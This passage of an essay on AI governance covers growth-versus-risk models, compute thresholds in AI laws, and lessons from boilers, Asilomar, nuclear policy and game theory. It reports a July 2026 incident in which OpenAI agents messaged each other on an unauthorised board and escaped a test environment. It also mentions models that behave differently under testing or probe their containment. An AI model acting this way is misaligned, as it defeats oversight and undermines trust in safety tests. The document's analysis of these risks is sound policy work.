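Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 100 years and 0.2% a year for the 100 years after that, and then better technology makes the world safe. X, the hazard summed over those 200 years, is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the chance of survival is 74%. If technology develops twice as fast, each period lasts only 50 years. X falls to 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to 86%, although people living 60 years from now face twice the yearly risk they otherwise would.

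Now suppose that safety depends on treaties and institutions that will take 200 years to build however fast technology develops. Faster development then means 50 years at an annual risk of 0.1% and 150 years at 0.2%. X, the sum of the annual risks, is 0.35, and the chance of survival falls to 70%. Whether faster development reduces the total risk therefore depends on whether it also brings safety sooner.

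The full model includes a decision about how much to spend on safety:

δ = cAᵃxᵇ

Here δ is the hazard rate, A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume (the rest goes to safety), and c is a constant. In the main example, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption the same and spend all the gains on safety, x halves and so does the hazard rate.

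While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than safety, so the hazard rate rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the hazard rate eventually falls. In the main example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of survival from about 65% to 65.7%. This small gain depends on a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which nobody has measured.

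The result holds only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough, as people consume more, that their well-being has an upper limit. New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a calculation by Charles Jones that shows how much this condition matters. Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. If each doubling of income always added the same amount to well-being, people would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being had an upper limit, they would stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%.

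The argument depends on the assumption that somebody chooses the right amount of safety and adjusts it as technology changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule instead, and faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. Rich societies do spend more on safety. According to New Things Under the Sun, the yearly cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018. But most such rules deal with ordinary accidents and pollution. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risks in 2020, a ten-thousandth of the American compliance cost, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think his estimate leaves out a lot of relevant spending.

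The model also gives a different answer if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever someone does it, speed doesn't change the total risk, but stopping reduces it. If experiments are riskier when many happen at once, going faster can increase the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the hazard rate. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, called its conclusions "not very robust", mainly because the model used one simple equation to represent everything that affects the risk. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high, which still leaves room for growth to be too fast.

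Slowing down may also gain less time than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long a milestone is delayed when developers put a smaller share of their resources into research. If those resources double every year and progress is proportional to them, halving the share delays a milestone three years away by about 11 months.

### Limits on size

Some rules treat more powerful technologies as riskier and become stricter above a certain size. The French boiler formula used pressure and diameter as the measure, the Asilomar statement used culture volume, and recent AI laws use computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53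 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations to train. A limit like this spares small developers most of the paperwork, and checking whether a model exceeds it is much easier than checking whether the model is dangerous.

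Pressure is a good measure of danger in a boiler, although it doesn't reflect wear, which caused many failures. Culture volume is a good measure when the danger is a toxin, since ten times the volume holds about ten times the poison, but a poor one for a contagious germ, because a single infected worker can start an outbreak.

Computation predicts danger less well than pressure does. It roughly tracks general ability among models built in the same way at the same time, but methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, after four years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a sixty-fourth of the computation, well below the limit. The limit also doesn't reflect what happens after training. The damage in the break-ins of July 2026 depended on how many agents were running, what they could reach and how well OpenAI had contained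 them.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, had partly addressed this problem by setting a training-compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU law lets the European Commission add models below its threshold, and lets developers argue that a model above it is not dangerous. These exceptions complicate the rule, but they make sense because the computing power used in training is a better guide to which models to examine than to which are safe.

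## Which historical lessons apply to AI

People who want rules for AI often look for a precedent, and nuclear weapons are their most common choice. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, mentions at least fifty other comparisons, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but thinks the nuclear one has become dominant.

A comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't very similar. Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review into four problem areas: the early years of a new technology, security and rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within one country. She found three uses of nuclear history that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

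One use of history is to borrow concepts. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed. Some researchers have adapted this idea to AI, suggesting that no country would try to dominate the others with superintelligence if its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Another use is to learn what fails. Soviet spies infiltrated the atomic bomb project, and Ord concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until the last moment, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind. A third use is to widen the range of policy options. Officials once seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines, which makes similar proposals for AI computing sound less absurd.

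Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI. This probably excluded anyone who thought nuclear history held no lessons for AI, so she was likely to find the comparison useful.

Copying an old policy is more demanding, because whatever made it work then must also be true of AI.

### A short voluntary pause

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research held partly because few laboratories could do the work and because researchers knew that a meeting in early 1975 would decide what followed. The scientists who asked for the pause also supplied many of the materials for the research.

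Only a few companies build the most capable AI, so that condition is partly met. But the head of Nvidia, their main chip supplier, wants to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. An AI company also has more to lose from a pause than most biologists had in 1974, when they mainly risked losing credit for a discovery.

The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months but gave no test for when to resume. Newer proposals are better on this point. According to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build stronger models, and would base the first threshold on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as reliable. The pauses of 2026 suggest that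 a company can stop some of its work alone for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence that rivals could stop together long enough to solve a hard problem.

### Inspection and insurance

Britain's boiler insurers could work out what to charge because explosions were common enough to count and mostly independent of one another. A company that insured 10,000 boilers at 3 shillings each collected £1,500 a year. At the insurers' rate of 2 explosions per 10,000 boilers, that left about £750 for each explosion, before other costs.

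Insurers could price ordinary AI failures, such as bad advice to a customer, in much the same way. But thousands of firms may use the same model, and one fault could lead all of them to make claims in the same week. An insurer with 10,000 such customers would face a risk closer to that of insuring one enormous boiler than 10,000 separate ones. It would also have no record of past claims to use in pricing a catastrophe.

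Some of the works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear liability law instead. An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would guarantee victims some compensation, but would also cap what companies pay for the worst accidents.

Companies could also inspect one another. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls AI firms "hostages of one another" and recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. American plant owners shared failure reports after Three Mile Island, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. But most of them were local monopolies, and a federal regulator could close their plants. AI companies compete for customers, and no American agency has comparable power over them. Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to copy, especially if developers agree beforehand which events they must report, as one author in Hatz's review suggests.

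### An atomic agency for AI

Several prominent people have suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) and both Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*). In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation "akin to nuclear weapons" (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue more generally in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before.

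Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by adding what a plant received to its opening stock, subtracting what it shipped, and comparing the result with what is there. If someone has taken a few kilograms of plutonium, the figures should not match. A similar check would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because copying leaves the original in place. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

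Chips are easier to count than copies of software, and few companies can make the best ones. Suppose an advanced chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations in 90 days would take about 3,200 such chips, which need a data centre that inspectors could probably find. One author in Hatz's review argues that checks on chips could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control. But hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every eight months, about 50 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after four years, and running a stolen copy could take even fewer.

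AI Frontiers argues that there is no obvious place for an AI treaty to draw a line, because AI's strategic value increases gradually. By contrast, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and having even an old one changes how other countries treat it.

Reaching a political agreement may be harder than carrying out inspections. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and China has seen recent calls for an AI slowdown in the same way, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that it is more urgent for countries to govern AI at home.

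Guterres tried again on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, but reports differ on how much he asked for. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) and The Brussels Times report that he asked for safeguards by the following year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking governments to "begin discussions", which would commit them to much less.

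### Proof of safety before operation

Reactor owners and drug companies have to make a case for safety before they can run a reactor or sell a drug. Some of the writers Hatz reviewed want AI developers to do the same, by showing that particular risks are below limits set in advance.

Safety testing works best if the product stays the same afterward and the test resembles normal use. A nuclear reactor's owner needs permission for important changes, whereas AI companies often retrain their models or connect them to new tools. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 trials without a serious failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 10,000. A model that people use 100 million times a day could pass such a test and still fail seriously 10,000 times a day. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even that limit is unreliable.

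An AI model can also be in operation before its public release. The break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing, so a check before release would have come too late. OpenAI's proposal would apply earlier, before developers build a stronger model.

Hatz found the literature on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. I think this optimism is more justified for procedures, such as outside review, than for claims that a catastrophe has a very low probability. Homeland Security News Wire is more pessimistic, arguing from past nuclear accidents that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety. But rules can reduce accidents without ending them, as the Steamboat Act of 1852 seems to have done.

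### Alarms that proved false

Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* describes a 16th-century vicar who wanted to root out printing and an Ohio school board that called the railway a device of Satan. It concludes that governments should regulate a technology's effects, such as railway rates, instead of the technology itself. Its claim that research on human-like AI is advancing more slowly than feared is out of date.

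These alarms are not a representative sample. But suppose that 95 of every 100 alarms are false, and that precautions always work and always cost the same. Taking precautions against all 100 would still be worthwhile if each true alarm concerned a harm more than 20 times as large as the cost of one precaution. A record of false alarms is therefore a better argument against expensive precautions than against cheap ones.

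The old alarms were harmless to ignore because people could build one telegraph line, see that nothing terrible happened, and build another. Many uses of AI can be tested the same way, but this approach doesn't work when a failure could be too large to recover from.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a more careful version of the argument. It argues that every earlier technological revolution eventually became governable, and proposes tests of whether AI is still following that pattern. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and another is whether harm grows faster than oversight. These tests are more informative than a count of past alarms because they could show either that AI fits the pattern or that it doesn't.

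### How different AI is

Critics of historical comparisons usually point out that private companies develop AI, that it has uses almost everywhere, and that it changes quickly. They also note that there has been no AI disaster like Hiroshima, and that AI systems can act on their own.

AI differs from the Manhattan Project in that it is under private control and has uses in many industries. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that private firms account for most of the investment in AI and hold most of the intellectual property. But private firms also built boilers and modified crops, and steam power had uses in most industries. These two differences are therefore reasons to look beyond nuclear weapons for historical lessons.

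The speed of technological change matters because governments learn slowly. According to Brookings, the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. The US Congress took 14 years to replace its first steamboat law with a better one, and AI companies might release dozens of generations of models in that time.

The lack of a shared shock may matter less than people think. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay arguing that the recent AI incidents are too remote from most people's lives to keep up political pressure. Disasters led to steamboat laws, but biologists paused their work without a disaster, and Hiroshima did not bring about international control of atomic energy.

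AI systems' ability to act by themselves has the weakest precedent. Microbes can spread without human help, but they do not plan to escape from a laboratory. The earlier cases therefore offer little guidance on how to contain an AI system that can look for flaws in its containment.

### Opposite lessons from Asilomar

People with very different views on AI can cite the Asilomar conference of 1975. Supporters of self-regulation can point out that scientists voluntarily paused experiments, wrote sensible rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. Critics can note that the organisers kept ethics and weapons off the agenda, and that two signatories of the pause letter had an undisclosed interest in a patent. Those who think fears of AI are exaggerated can cite an experiment in which mice ate bacteria carrying a tumour virus and stayed healthy.

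Soon after Asilomar, the NIH made its guidelines on recombinant DNA a condition of funding, and most of the researchers needed its money. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, who have set no similar condition, so Asilomar is weaker support for relying on voluntary rules for AI. The biologists could also test their worst fear safely in mice within a few years, while nobody has found an equally convincing test for loss of control over AI.

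### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Gibbons accepts part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer mainly to investors.

Second, Gibbons argues that "surety", the US military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control, is much harder to achieve for AI because companies make money by distributing their models widely. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and found a way out of their test environment. But the near misses Sagan describes suggest that nuclear surety was also weaker in practice than on paper.

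Gibbons also criticises talk of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI. The Americans began the original project partly because they feared a German bomb. Hitler had decided against a crash programme by June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), but the Americans did not know this at the time. Their mistake is a good argument for finding out what a rival is doing before racing it.

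### Cold War games

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to three standard problems in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. For two AI developers, the best choices are:

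| Game | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race |
| Chicken | Race | Slow down |
| Stag Hunt | Slow down | Race |

The right policy depends on which game the race resembles. In a Stag Hunt, each side only needs to know that the other will slow down, so good inspections might be enough. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so inspections would help only if the agreement also penalized racing.

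Kluth notes that players can reach stability if they meet repeatedly. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If any betrayal makes both race from then on, slowing down is worthwhile if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. A developer that expects to win the race soon has much less reason to cooperate.

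Kluth thinks Chicken fits AI better, because an accident could cause a crash even if neither side wants one. He hopes the United States and China will play the Stag Hunt instead. They can't just choose to, because the game depends on what each stands to gain or lose, but agreements could change those stakes. He admits that the models no longer apply if AI systems become players, because an AI may not share the human wish to avoid catastrophe.

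### AI critics as Luddites

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* predicts that workers' opposition to AI will fail, as the Luddites' did. Britain had as many as a million textile workers, but active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, and most people gained from cheaper cloth. Similarly, a young lawyer may lose work to AI while everyone else pays less for legal help. The article concedes that AI threatens a larger share of workers, including professionals with far more political influence than the croppers (skilled cloth finishers) had.

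A reader commenting below the article replies that cognitive work is different. The reader argues that earlier machines extended what people could do, whereas AI replaces analysis and writing and could also take over the new jobs that displaced workers might move into. This is a serious objection, because people still did all the mental work when they used 19th-century machines. But it doesn't show that AI will do every new job as well or as cheaply as people, and the job losses would be permanent only if it did.

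The comparison also confuses whether opposition succeeds with whether it is justified, since the Luddites lost but were right that machines threatened their trades. Opposition sometimes does succeed. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, and many European countries have kept out genetically modified crops. Those campaigns relied more on voters and consumers than on workers who feared for their jobs, so AI's opponents may do better if they can appeal to voters and consumers too.

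### Few cases and no reruns

All these lessons come from very few cases. There was one Baruch Plan and one Asilomar conference, and nobody can test whether the Baruch Plan would have succeeded if Stalin had been less suspicious. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether private firms are in charge or whether a disaster has happened, can combine in 32 ways, and nine debates can cover at most nine of them. Someone who looks for a feature that explains why one policy worked and another failed will nearly always find several.

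People can also choose which part of a historical case to compare with AI. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* uses the Manhattan Project as a lesson in scientists' responsibility. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war, on the grounds that AI is likely to do harm through a series of disruptions, such as the spread of disinformation. Hatz adds that AI may change so quickly that a comparison is out of date before researchers finish studying it.

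Famous cases are also overrepresented. A fairer test would list the technologies people argued about in a given year, such as 1950, and track what happened to all of them, including those now mostly forgotten.
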